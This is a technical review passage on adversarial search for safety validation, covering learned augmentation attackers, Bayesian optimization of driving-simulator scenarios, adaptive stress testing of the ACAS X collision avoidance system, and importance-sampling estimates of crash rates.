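The first two columns give accuracy. The learned attacker did worse than well-tuned Gaussian noise when trained without replay, but with replay it beat Gaussian noise by less than a point on damage other than noise.

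The last column tests the defence fairly because Rusak and colleagues trained new generators against each finished classifier. Training on learned noise made the classifier about six times as resistant to that noise. It helped much less against attacks that fit a separate pattern to each image. Under such attacks, with changes of size 0.12, the standard network's accuracy was 41.1% and the noise-trained network's was 50.1%. These attacks can also coordinate changes across pixels, which the generator can't, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing one attacker among all images.

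An attacker can also overfit to the model it trained against. When Zhang and colleagues trained a Wide-ResNet on CIFAR10 with policies learned using ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the error was 2.45%, compared with 1.90% for policies learned alongside the Wide-ResNet.

### Edits that destroy the label

The easiest way to raise a classifier's loss is to make the image unrecognisable. Volpi and Murino did not check for this during the search and relied on mild edits and short chains to prevent it. Their face detector tended to fail when the edits hid or damaged features such as the nose, so some of the faces it missed may have been hard for people to see too. Zhang and colleagues kept their edits to moderate strengths.

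Suzuki (2022), in *TeachAugment*, used a second classifier, the teacher, as a check. The attacker is a network that recolours, shifts and distorts images, and it maximizes the difference between two losses:

$$\max_{\psi}\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[L\big(f_\theta(a_\psi(x))\big) - L\big(f_{\bar\theta}(a_\psi(x))\big)\Big]$$

where a is the attacker's edit, θ is the weights of the classifier in training and θ̄ is the teacher's weights, a running average of θ. If an edit turns the image black, a ten-class classifier and its teacher might both guess evenly among the classes, with a loss of 2.3 each, so the attacker gains nothing. An edit that gives the classifier a loss of 1.5 and the teacher a loss of 0.4 scores 1.1.

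Suzuki compared objectives using the same attacker and training procedure:

| Objective | CIFAR10 error | CIFAR-100 error |
|---|---|---|
| No learned attacker | 3.1% | 18.4% |
| Adversarial AutoAugment's objective | 3.6% | 19.4% |
| Difference from teacher | 2.5% | 16.8% |

Without the teacher, the attacker produced unrecognisable images and the classifier ended up worse than with no attacker. The comparison puts Adversarial AutoAugment at a disadvantage, because Suzuki's recolouring network can change an image far more than the moderate edits that method was designed for. Suzuki also replayed old attackers, and leaving this out raised the errors to 2.7% on CIFAR-10 and 17.3% on CIFAR-100. Training took about three times as long as usual, and the gain over RandAugment, which picks edits at random, was small. Suzuki's method had an error of 2.5% against RandAugment's 2.7% on CIFAR-10, 16.8%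 against 16.7% on CIFAR-100, and 22.2% against 22.4% on ImageNet.

A teacher also weakens worst-case training when it shares the classifier's mistakes. Suppose an edit leaves an image clear to a person, but both models misclassify it, with a loss of 3.0 for the classifier and 2.8 for the teacher. The edit scores only the difference, 0.2, so the attacker will tend to select milder edits, and training will rarely correct the shared mistake. A teacher made from the classifier's own recent weights is likely to share many of its mistakes.

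AdA instead measures the structural similarity between each edited image and the original. If the two differ too much, it blends the edited image with the original until they are close enough. This check doesn't depend on a classifier, but it may miss damage to a small detail that determines the label. Even with this check, accuracy on unchanged CIFAR10 images fell from 91.17% to 75.18% when AdA used a compression network that blurred small pictures.

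*A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets* (2026) also penalizes edits that change an image too much, but it uses the attacker to disrupt patterns that protect datasets from being learned. Some dataset owners add these faint patterns to their images so that a model learns them instead of the content. Edits that greatly raise a model's loss are likely to disrupt the patterns, so a learned policy searches for such edits by gradient ascent. The policy can become specialised, which can be a problem for kinds of pattern it has not trained on.

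Genetic search can enforce such limits more simply by discarding any candidate that breaks a rule, whether or not the rule has a gradient. The survey *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (2026) describes evolutionary search as particularly useful when a valid perturbation has to preserve an input's meaning, structure or function.

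## Driving scenarios: Bayesian optimization of simulator parameters

Volpi and Murino's genetic search could try thousands of edit chains because a classifier labels an image quickly. In a detailed driving simulator, one run can take several minutes, so a tester may have time for only about a hundred. Bayesian optimization suits such small searches because it uses the scores of all earlier runs to choose the next one.

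### Scenario templates and scores

*Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI* (2021) describes falsification as a systematic search for inputs that break a specification. The search starts with a scenario template, such as a car approaching a slower one on a highway. A few numbers complete the template, such as the two speeds and the gap between the cars. These numbers are the perturbation parameters, and their allowed ranges form the perturbation set. The simulator then runs the driving system in the completed scenario, and a score measures how close the run came to failure.

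A common score is time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed. If a car travelling at 25 m/s is 30 metres behind one at 15 m/s, the time to collision is 3 seconds. Another score is post-encroachment time, the time between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it. Both scores distinguish a near miss from a comfortable pass, which a record of crashes can't do.

Choosing the parameter ranges takes as much care as choosing the score. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) describes the central challenge as finding scenarios that expose failures but could still occur on a real road.

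Each query is slow because the simulator has to model the sensors, the vehicle's physics and the surrounding traffic throughout the run. In tests reported in *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026), an emergency-braking run took about 30 seconds in the simulator CARLA, and a highway run took more than 5 minutes in BeamNG.tech. At 5 minutes per run, a grid of 775 points would take almost three days.

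### The Gaussian process and the choice of the next run

Bayesian optimization works like this:

1. Run a few seed scenarios spread across the perturbation set.
2. Fit a statistical model to the scores.
3. Use an acquisition rule to choose the next setting from the model's predictions.
4. Run the simulator there, add the score to the data and return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

The usual model is a Gaussian process. It treats the scores at any group of settings as jointly normal, with similar scores at nearby settings. A function called the kernel sets how closely the scores at two settings x and x′ are related:

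$$k(x,x') = \sigma_f^2 \exp\Big(-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \frac{(x_i-x_i')^2}{\ell_i^2}\Big)$$

The length scale ℓᵢ says how far parameter i must change before the scores have little to do with each other, and σ_f sets how widely the scores vary. The fitting step picks the values that make the observed scores most probable. The predicted mean and variance at a new setting x\* are then

$$\mu(x_*) = k_*^{\mathsf T} K^{-1} y, \qquad \sigma^2(x_*) = k(x_*,x_*) - k_*^{\mathsf T} K^{-1} k_*$$

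Here y lists the past scores, K holds the kernel values for every pair of past runs, and k\* holds the kernel values between the new setting and each past run. The mean is a weighted sum of past scores. The variance is zero at a setting the simulator has already run and grows with distance from the data.

If repeated runs can differ, the model adds a noise variance to the diagonal of K. Osikowicz, McMinn and colleagues ran 9,729 scenarios twice in the MetaDrive simulator, and 1.52% gave a different result the second time (*Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization for Simulation Based Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*).

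One acquisition rule, probability of improvement, picks the setting most likely to beat the best score so far, y⁺, by at least a margin ξ:

$$\mathrm{PI}(x) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu(x) - y^+ - \xi}{\sigma(x)}\right)$$

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Thompson sampling instead draws one random function from the Gaussian process and picks the setting where that function is highest. An uncertain setting sometimes gets a high value in the draw, so the search visits it occasionally even if its mean is low.

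### One selection step

Suppose only the car's speed varies, and a higher score means more danger. Runs at 10 and 20 m/s scored −0.5 and 1.0 relative to the expected average. The length scale is 5 m/s, σ_f is 1, and there is no noise.

A candidate speed of 15 m/s is one length scale from each past run, so its kernel value with each is e^(−1/2), or 0.61. The past runs are two length scales apart, so their kernel value with each other is e^(−2), or 0.14. Multiplying the inverse of K by the scores gives weights of −0.65 and 1.09, so the mean is 0.61 × (−0.65 + 1.09) = 0.27. The same calculation for two other speeds completes the table.

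| Speed | Mean | Standard deviation | PI, ξ = 0 | PI, ξ = 0.3 | Chance that Thompson sampling picks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s | 0.27 | 0.59 | 11% | 4% | 21% |
| 22 m/s | 0.97 | 0.38 | 47% | 19% | 55% |
| 25 m/s | 0.65 | 0.79 | 33% | 21% | 24% |

With no margin, probability of improvement picks 22 m/s, close to the best run so far. A margin of 0.3 moves the choice to 25 m/s, where the model is less certain. Thompson sampling could pick any of the three.

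If a simulator run at 25 m/s then gives a score of 1.6, the update raises the model's mean at the untested speed of 22 m/s from 0.97 to 1.38 and cuts the standard deviation there from 0.38 to 0.16.

### A highway planner tested by grid and by Bayesian optimization

In *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function*, Awasthi, Imran and colleagues (2025) tested a motion planner on a straight two-lane highway, where the car comes up behind another vehicle. The planner repeatedly solves an optimization problem to choose the car's steering, acceleration and braking. A hard constraint stops the car from hitting the vehicle ahead, but the planner can still fail, either because the car leaves the road while overtaking or because the solver finds no valid plan at the start.

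They first ran a full grid, once with three parameters and once with six, and grouped the results with a clustering algorithm. Each type of failure formed one cluster.

| Parameters | Grid runs | Off-road failures | No plan at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both speeds and the gap | 1,331 | 56 | 52 |
| The same, plus lane position, wind and road friction | 19,800 | 6,174 | 720 |

Bayesian optimization began with five seed runs per parameter and stopped once it found at least one failure in each cluster. Awasthi and colleagues repeated each version ten times. They used either the car's largest sideways displacement or the solver's status as the score.

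With three parameters and a limit of 150 runs, the typical search needed fewer than 100 runs to find each cluster. Thompson sampling was more reliable than probability of improvement, which failed to find both clusters in five of ten repeats with the displacement score and in two of ten with the solver status. After finding an off-road failure, probability of improvement tended to keep testing similar settings.

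With six parameters, Thompson sampling on displacement found off-road failures quickly but was slow to find solver failures, taking 472 runs in one repeat. When the solver finds no plan, the car never moves, so its recorded displacement is the 1.75 metres of its starting position and the failure looks like a very safe run. The other score, solver status, stays at zero until the first solver failure, so it gives the model nothing to learn from before then. Alternating between the two scores found the solver failures sooner and more consistently. Awasthi and colleagues put the saving over the grid at two orders of magnitude.

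### How random draws would have compared

Awasthi and colleagues compared Bayesian optimization only with the full grid, which keeps running long after it has found both types of failure. The cluster sizes allow a rough estimate for random draws with the same stopping rule:

| Parameters | Share of settings in each cluster | Average draws to find both | Draws for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 4.2% and 3.9% | 37 | 90 |
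| Six | 31.2% and 3.6% | 28 | 81 |

With six parameters, random sampling would on average find both clusters within the 30 seed runs, and the probability that it would need more than 472 runs is below one in ten million. Most of the saving over the grid therefore probably comes from stopping early, and the study doesn't show that the Gaussian process did better than random sampling.

The estimate also explains why the search scaled so well. Although the grid grew fifteenfold, solver failures remained almost as common, and off-road failures became far more common because strong wind and slippery roads destabilize the car. A failure that needed a narrow combination of all six parameters would be a much harder test.

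The stopping rule also relies on the grid results. Without them, a tester wouldn't know that there were two clusters to find, or when to stop. Awasthi and colleagues say that they oversimplified the driving conditions for the demonstration. The road has no bends, there is only one other vehicle, and the tests leave out the perception software.

### One worst case and many failure regions

As with camera viewpoints, fixing only the worst failure can leave others in place. In *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?*, Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024) argue that a search should find failures spread across the whole failing area.

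Counting failures can hide this problem. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin and colleagues compared three versions of an evolutionary search. The first ran every scenario in a detailed simulator. The second used a surrogate, a model that predicts the score, and skipped the simulator when the prediction was clear enough. Bayesian optimization, by contrast, uses its model to choose runs but still simulates each one. The third version, also called SimFusion, used a simpler, faster simulator when it predicted that this would give the same verdict as the detailed one. The table gives the average number of failures that the detailed simulator confirmed, followed by the share of failure clusters covered.

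| Search | Emergency braking | Car cutting in | Highway lane change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed simulator only | 76, 60% | 129, 83% | 16, 77% |
| With surrogate | 164, 11% | 88, 17% | 37, 55% |
| SimFusion | 247, 94% | 177, 100% | 44, 88% |

In the braking scenario, the surrogate more than doubled the number of failures found but covered far fewer kinds. SimFusion did best on both measures, but its 100% coverage counts only the kinds of failure that at least one of the compared searches found, and they may all have missed others. When Sorokin and colleagues took a sample of braking tests that had passed in the simpler simulator and reran them in the detailed one, 20% failed.

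A search can also aim for coverage directly. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) looks for the boundary where a small change in a parameter turns a pass into a failure. It locates the boundary by narrowing the interval that contains it, then reports how much of the boundary it has tested. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) instead chooses a small set of scenarios that reveals failures of different severity under varied conditions.

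### Comparisons with random and evolutionary search

In *AdvSim*, Wang, Pun and colleagues (2021) compared several search methods on recorded traffic. They changed the path of one nearby vehicle, simulated the lidar data that the self-driving car would have received, and measured how often the path planned by P3, a lidar-based planner, led to a collision within five seconds.

| Search | Queries per scenario | Collisions |
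|---|---|---|
| None | – | 8.5% |
| Random steps | 100 | 14.7% |
| Natural evolution strategies | 400 | 19.1% |
| Genetic | 1,600 | 23.3% |
| Bayesian optimization | 75 | 28.5% |

Bayesian optimization caused the most collisions with the fewest queries. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the small number of parameters and note that the score is not smooth, which hurts methods that estimate gradients. Unlike worst-of-k, the random search here took random steps from the recorded scenario and reversed any that didn't raise the score, so it could get stuck at a low local maximum.

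Osikowicz and colleagues compared their multi-fidelity method, which could save time by lowering the simulator's frame rate, with ordinary Bayesian optimization and independent random draws, at an equal budget of 100 full-quality runs. They measured the gap between the worst scenario found and the worst of 100,000. Over the whole search, the multi-fidelity method reduced this gap by 36.7% compared with random draws and by 16.8% compared with ordinary Bayesian optimization. These figures imply that ordinary Bayesian optimization reduced the gap by about 24% compared with random draws. By the end, the multi-fidelity method was no better than ordinary Bayesian optimization. It beat random draws in about 69% of paired comparisons, a real but modest advantage.

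*Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) found that an adaptive neighbourhood search covered more of the safety-critical cases than either a genetic algorithm or 11,000 random tests.

A grid may be enough for a single parameter. *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model* (2026) used 60 runs of Bayesian optimization to choose when a pedestrian starts to cross, within a 12-second range. A grid of 60 runs would test that range every 0.2 seconds, and according to the paper, a grid would have been feasible.

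### Many parameters, discrete choices and sudden jumps

Adding parameters can make the search find fewer crashes, even though it gives the search more ways to cause one. Wang and colleagues used Bayesian optimization to change the paths of up to five vehicles at once. The collision rate rose from 32.0% with one vehicle to 33.5% with two, then fell to 26.9% with five. In principle, adding vehicles can't make the worst case milder, because the search could leave the other four paths almost unchanged. Wang and colleagues suggest that the search had too few physically plausible combinations of paths to choose from.

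Osikowicz and colleagues cite a limit of about 20 parameters for Gaussian processes. Their scenarios had 461, covering the road layout and up to 40 other vehicles. Many were categories, such as the type of junction. Coding a curve as 1 and a roundabout as 2 places them closer to each other than to block type 5, but these distances are arbitrary. On these scenarios, a Gaussian process had an R² of −20.7, far worse than always predicting the average score. A random forest, which averages many decision trees and can separate categories, had an R² of 0.83, so they used it in their search.

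The comparison puts the Gaussian process at a disadvantage because every model used scikit-learn's default settings, which keep the Gaussian process's length scale fixed at 1 for every parameter. With 461 parameters, almost every new scenario is then far from all the data, and the prediction falls back to zero. A Gaussian process with fitted length scales might have done better, though probably not as well as the forest.

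Sudden jumps in the score are a problem even with one parameter, because the kernel above assumes that the score varies smoothly. If the score jumps from safe to failed at a certain speed, the fit can either blur the jump or shorten the length scale, and with a short length scale each run gives little information about nearby parameter values. Searching on a graded score and checking for failure separately partly avoids this problem, provided that the graded score responds to every type of failure.

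### Retraining a planner on the failures

Wang and colleagues also used their search in robust training. They first trained P3 normally, then trained it further on scenarios that the search had made dangerous. The human driver's recorded path still served as the correct answer, because the search allowed only changes that left this path safe. For comparison, they trained another copy on challenging recorded scenarios without the search.

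| Further training | Collisions, original scenarios | Collisions, searched scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5% | 32.0% |
| Challenging recorded scenarios | 7.0% | 21.1% |
| Searched scenarios | 7.3% | 17.7% |

The challenging recorded scenarios alone gave about three quarters of the improvement on searched scenarios. The search reduced collisions by a further 3.4 points.

The test scenarios found by search came from attacks on the original planner, and Wang and colleagues report no new search against the retrained one. A new search would probably find more failures. The original P3 collided in 32.0% of the scenarios found by attacking it, but in only 6.8% to 14.0% of those found by attacking three other planners, so each planner has its own weaknesses. The test was also simpler than real driving, because the planner followed a fixed five-second path and couldn't react as the scene changed.

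### What type-approval rules accept from simulation

Type approval is the official check that a vehicle design must pass before sale. *UN Regulation No. 157* covers automated lane-keeping systems. According to Awasthi and colleagues, it already permits some simulation when a manufacturer seeks approval for a variant of a system. The simulated tests may run the driving software alone or include the physical control hardware. *Automotive Industry Insights*, from the automotive standards body ASAM, suggests that scenario-based simulation could also support the risk argument in an application under this regulation.

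Newer rules put more weight on the simulation's credibility. A UN regulation on driver assistance, published on EUR-Lex, has an annex on assessing virtual test tools. In June 2026 the UN adopted its first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles, which take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026) reports that manufacturers must carry out credible testing, provide structured evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk, and monitor vehicles in service. In November, Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* announced an ISO standard for showing that virtual test results are trustworthy.

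Failures found by scenario search may not be credible in practice, because they can depend on the choice of simulator. In Sorokin and colleagues' tests, the simple and detailed simulators gave different pass/fail results in 21.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 37.7% for the other.

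## Aircraft and traffic simulation: searching over sequences of disturbances

A scenario template sets a few numbers before a simulation starts, but drivers and pilots make choices throughout it. If another aircraft could take any of ten actions each second, a 50-second encounter would allow 10⁵⁰ sequences, far too many to test with a grid search. A search can instead build a harmful sequence step by step, returning to the choices that brought earlier runs closer to failure.

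### The most likely path to a near collision

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) applied this approach to prototypes of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to replace the older TCAS. Both systems track nearby aircraft and tell the pilot to climb, descend or hold a vertical speed, usually 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. The method, called adaptive stress testing (AST), dates from 2015.

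In each simulated second, a statistical model fitted to US radar data gives probabilities for how each pilot might change speed, turn rate and vertical speed. These changes are the disturbances. When ACAS X issues an instruction, the pilot starts to obey it after five seconds, or after three for later instructions. From then on, only speed and turn rate are random. A run fails if two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, which counts as a near mid-air collision.

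A search for failure alone would find little of use, because an unrestricted adversary can nearly always cause a crash. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into our lane at the last moment. If the perturbation set includes that swerve, the worst case is a crash for every driving system, good or bad. AST therefore looks for the most likely sequence that ends in failure:

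$$\max_{x_1,\dots,x_T}\; \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to failure at the end}$$

where x is the disturbance at step t and s is the state of the simulation. If the disturbances are independent and normally distributed around zero, the most likely failure is the one with the smallest disturbances, measured in standard deviations. Manitest's search for the smallest transform that changes a label has the same form.

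The reward at each step is log p(x | s), so the total rises with the likelihood of the whole sequence. At the end, the search receives a fixed reward for a failure, or a penalty equal to the distance by which the aircraft missed each other. The table shows three invented runs with the failure reward set to zero.

| Run | Sum of log-likelihoods | Outcome | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary flight | −3 | Miss by 800 feet | −803 |
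| One sudden dive | −14 | Near collision | −14 |
| Three moderate turns | −9 | Near collision | −9 |

Both failures score far above the miss. The moderate turns score above the dive because they are e⁵ (about 148) times as likely. The miss distance guides the search before it has found any failure.

### Tree search over random seeds

The search could not read or set the internal state of ACAS X, which came as compiled software. Lee and colleagues controlled only the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. A seed fixes which random numbers come next, so replaying the same seeds reproduces the same encounter. Neighbouring seeds produce unrelated disturbances, so gradient ascent and CMA-ES would have no direction to follow. Monte Carlo tree search doesn't need one:

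1. Start at the beginning of the encounter, with a tree that records the seed sequences tried so far.
2. At a point that the search has visited N times, try a new random seed if it has tried fewer than 0.5 × N^0.85 seeds there. Otherwise, reuse the seed with the highest value of Q + c√(ln N / n).
3. On reaching a point outside the tree, add it and finish the run with random seeds.
4. Add up the rewards, update the averages along the path and remember the best run.

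Q is the average reward that followed a seed, n is the number of times the search has used that seed, and c sets how much extra weight the search gives to seeds it has rarely tried. After 100 visits to a point, the search has tried about 25 seeds there, so it can return to promising ones instead of drawing a new one every time. Other researchers have replaced the tree with deep reinforcement learning to test self-driving cars.

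### Near collisions found in ACAS X

With 2,000 runs per encounter, the search found near collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters. With 1,000 runs per encounter, it found near collisions in 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. Lee and colleagues also compared tree search with independent random (Monte Carlo) simulation on two-aircraft encounters, giving both methods equal computing time. Random simulation found no near collisions at any time limit, while tree search found more as the limit increased.

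The 18% is not an estimate of risk, because the encounters began in positions likely to lead to a near collision and the search then chose the pilots' actions.

One of the most useful findings involved encounters between three aircraft. ACAS X works pair by pair to decide which aircraft climbs and which descends, and in rare cases each aircraft receives conflicting messages from the other two. All three then get the same instruction and close in without separating vertically. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it. One such encounter had a probability density of 5.8 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁶ for another three-aircraft failure of about the same length. These densities give only a rough ranking, because each extra second multiplies the density by another factor.

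Other failures depended on very unusual flying, such as a pilot manoeuvring hard against an instruction before obeying it. Lee and colleagues thought some sudden manoeuvres were even rarer than their model implied, because the simulator left out the earlier alerts that warn pilots about nearby traffic. Weighting by likelihood removes implausible failures only if the model gives them a low enough probability.

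Lee and colleagues also searched for encounters in which one system fails and the other doesn't. They ran two simulators with the same seeds and rewarded a failure in one and a wide miss in the other. They kept the ten best paths from each of 2,700 starting positions. They found 28 near collisions, from 10 starting positions, with ACAS X but not TCAS, and 39, from 22 starting positions, with TCAS but not ACAS X.

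The counts suggest that ACAS X is safer than TCAS, but they don't measure how much safer. Random simulation of about six million encounters gives a direct estimate, with near collisions in 0.0174% of encounters for ACAS X and 0.0218% for TCAS.

### Failure probability as a different target

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) treats finding a failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure as separate tasks. Their results can rank systems differently. Suppose system A fails in only one sequence, which has a probability of 1 in a million, and system B fails in 1,000 sequences, each with a probability of 1 in 100 million. A looks worse if we compare their most likely failures, but B fails ten times as often.

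Like the tolerance in probabilistically robust learning, failure probability suits ordinary traffic better than an attacker, who can repeat the one sequence that works.

Random simulation estimates the probability of failure by counting failures, so it needs many runs when failures are rare. Estimating a probability p with a relative standard error of ε takes about 1/(pε²) runs. For a probability of 1 in 100,000 and an error of 10%, that is ten million runs.

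Importance sampling needs fewer runs because it draws from a distribution q that makes failures more common, then corrects for the change with weights:

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[x_i \text{ fails}]\;\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

In a hypothetical encounter with three steps, the other aircraft turns towards ours with probability 0.01 at each step, and the two nearly collide only if it turns all three times. The true failure probability is 0.01³, or 1 in a million.

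If the simulator raises the chance of each turn to 0.5, one run in eight fails. Each failure has a weight of (0.01/0.5)³ = 0.000008. If 104 of 800 runs fail, the estimate is 104 × 0.000008 / 800, or 1.04 in a million. The relative standard error is about 9%, and random simulation would need about 114 million runs to reach the same error.

The estimate can be badly wrong if q doesn't raise the probability of another kind of failure. Suppose an altimeter fault, with a probability of 1 in 100,000, also causes a near collision, and the simulator leaves that probability unchanged. The true failure probability is now 11 in a million, but 800 runs would miss the fault 99.2% of the time and usually give an estimate near 1 in a million. The method is still unbiased, because the few batches that include the fault can give estimates far too high, which bring the average up to the true value. But a tester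 who runs only one batch would probably get an estimate that looks precise and is about one-eleventh of the true value. Lipkis and Agogino (2023) likewise warn in *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* that accelerating the process can make the probabilities misleading.

### Rare-event simulation of highway driving

*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) applied importance sampling to a self-driving car and five other vehicles on a 2 km stretch of a California highway. Neural networks trained on recorded traffic drove the other vehicles. Each run drew starting positions, angles and speeds, along with 404 network weights. The search therefore chose at the start of each run how the other vehicles would drive, and their sequence of actions followed from that choice.

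The cross-entropy method found a good sampling distribution by repeatedly moving it towards the worst runs, much as CMA-ES does. It keeps the most dangerous 1% of each batch and gives more weight to runs that are likely in normal traffic. Under the learned distribution, other vehicles boxed in the tested car, and those behind it drove about 20% faster.

O'Kelly and colleagues report that the method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as random simulation. The table shows their estimates of how often the time to collision fell below 0.14 seconds for a car that steered by lidar.

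| Method | Runs for the estimate | Events per million runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,300,000 | 12.4 | 3.1 |
| Random | 100,000 | 20.0 | 14.1 |
| Cross-entropy | 100,000 | 19.8 | 8.9 |

The 100,000 cross-entropy runs were about as precise as 160,000 to 250,000 random runs. But learning the distribution had already taken 500,000 runs (100 batches of 5,000), more than the method saved. The method did save simulation for a car that steered by camera, for which O'Kelly and colleagues used 20 batches of 1,000 runs to learn the distribution. In that case, 70,000 runs in total were as precise as roughly 180,000 to 320,000 random runs.

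The estimates may also have missed some dangerous scenarios. At a looser threshold of 0.19 seconds, the cross-entropy estimate for the lidar car was 0.108%, while 1.3 million random runs gave 0.133%. The gap is about 2.5 standard errors, which could be due to chance, but missing one kind of failure would also make the estimate too low.

### Dense reinforcement learning as a traffic adversary

Feng, Sun and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Nature, 2023), trained a network to choose when another car should do something dangerous. Every tenth of a second, a model of natural traffic gives each car probabilities for 33 actions: 31 levels of acceleration or braking and a lane change to either side. A separate risk measure identifies the most threatening car and manoeuvre. The network sets only the probability of that manoeuvre, and the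 other cars follow the traffic model.

Ordinary reinforcement learning works poorly here because almost every moment is harmless, and the network learns nothing about crashes from those moments. Dense reinforcement learning removes the moments when no available action would change the chance of a crash, and trains on the rest. Feng and colleagues prove that this doesn't change the gradient's average or increase its variance. They tested both methods on a simpler task, in which the network controlled eight cars and its only goal was to cause crashes. With dense training, which dropped 99.3% of the time steps, the network learned to cause more crashes. With ordinary training, it didn't improve.

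Importance-sampling weights keep the crash estimate unbiased. If a car would naturally cut in with a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the network raises this to 0.2, the weight of a run where it cuts in is multiplied by 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005. If the car doesn't cut in, the weight is multiplied by 0.9999/0.8, or about 1.25. Moments when the network leaves the natural probabilities unchanged have a factor of 1.

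The weights vary less when interventions are rare, because each one multiplies the weight by another factor. If the factors are independent, with an average of 1 and a variance of 0.05, their product has a variance of 0.16 after three interventions and about 570 after 130. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) had already found, in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, that sparse interventions could reduce the miles needed without introducing bias.

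The network's reward penalizes crashes that have large weights, because these make the estimate less precise. A run without a crash has a reward of zero, the highest possible, so a network that trains only on its own runs can earn a high reward by avoiding crashes that are hard to evaluate. When Feng and colleagues trained it this way, the tests underestimated the crash rate. They therefore collected the training runs with a fixed policy that attempts the dangerous manoeuvre 1% of the time and otherwise follows natural traffic, so that the training data can still include crashes the network would avoid.

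The table gives the number of tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30% either way, with 90% confidence.

| Setting | Natural traffic | Learned adversary | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car on a highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
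| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

On the 400 m highway, the adversary made crashes about 20,000 times as common, but the speed-up was only 2,100-fold. About 9,300 tests would have been enough if every crash had the same weight, but the weights were unequal, which raised the number to 91,000.

Feng and colleagues used a simpler traffic model for the track tests, which combined a real car with virtual traffic, so the speed-ups from those tests aren't comparable with the others. They trained the adversary on 500 processor cores, and none of the speed-ups include that computation. The omission matters less if testers can reuse the adversary, which gave a speed-up of about 1,000 on a second driving system without retraining.

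Feng and colleagues checked the weighted crash rates against 234 million simulated tests in natural traffic on the 400 m highway. At the measured crash rate, those tests contained only about 37 crashes, so they are a reasonable check on the total crash rate but a weak one on the rates of individual crash types. The estimate is unbiased only with respect to the traffic model, which covers vehicles and road layouts but not weather. On the tracks, the car received the positions of the virtual vehicles by radio, so these tests did not cover its ability to detect them.

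### Generative models of failures

The ideal distribution for importance sampling contains only failures, in proportion to their natural probability:

$$q^*(x) = \frac{\mathbf{1}[x \text{ fails}]\;p(x)}{P(\text{failure})}$$

Every run drawn from the optimal importance sampling distribution would have a weight equal to the failure probability, so a single run would give that probability exactly. Writing down this distribution requires already knowing the failure probability, but a generative model can learn an approximation from failures that a search has found. The thesis *Algorithms for black-box safety validation* approximates the distribution with a sampler that uses the current state to choose each disturbance.

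Such a model can produce many different failures, whereas AST concentrates on the most likely one. But the model is likely to leave out any kind of failure that was missing from its training data, which would make the estimate too low, as in the altimeter example. Markov chain Monte Carlo can sample from the same distribution by repeatedly changing a known failure, but small changes rarely cross the safe region between two kinds of failure.

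The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, covers falsification, failure-probability estimation and formal methods for computing which states a system can reach. A 2025 talk at JuliaCon, a programming conference, applied some of the book's algorithms to two aircraft on a collision course. The disturbances were errors in the controller's observations, which Lee and colleagues had left out by using noiseless sensors. The review *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) reports that AST has spread to flight management systems, self-driving cars and large language models.

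DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes a process that combines search with statistics. A surrogate model first locates the likely failure region, importance sampling then concentrates tests there, and a final step uses statistics to certify a failure probability.

### What a search without failures shows

By the formula for random draws, if N independent runs produce no failure, the failure probability is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. For a million runs, that bound is about 3 in a million under the simulator's distribution of encounters.

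Importance-sampling runs without a failure can justify a much weaker conclusion than the same number of clean random runs. In the three-step encounter, 800 clean random runs would put the failure probability below 0.37%. If importance sampling raised the chance of each turn to 0.5, 800 clean runs would only put it below 2.9%. The other aircraft makes no turns in 97% of natural encounters, but this happens in only an eighth of the importance-sampling runs, so they would be more likely to miss failures that occur without turns. If the tester could prove that every failure needs three turns, the upper limit from the importance-sampling runs would drop to about 3 in 100 million.

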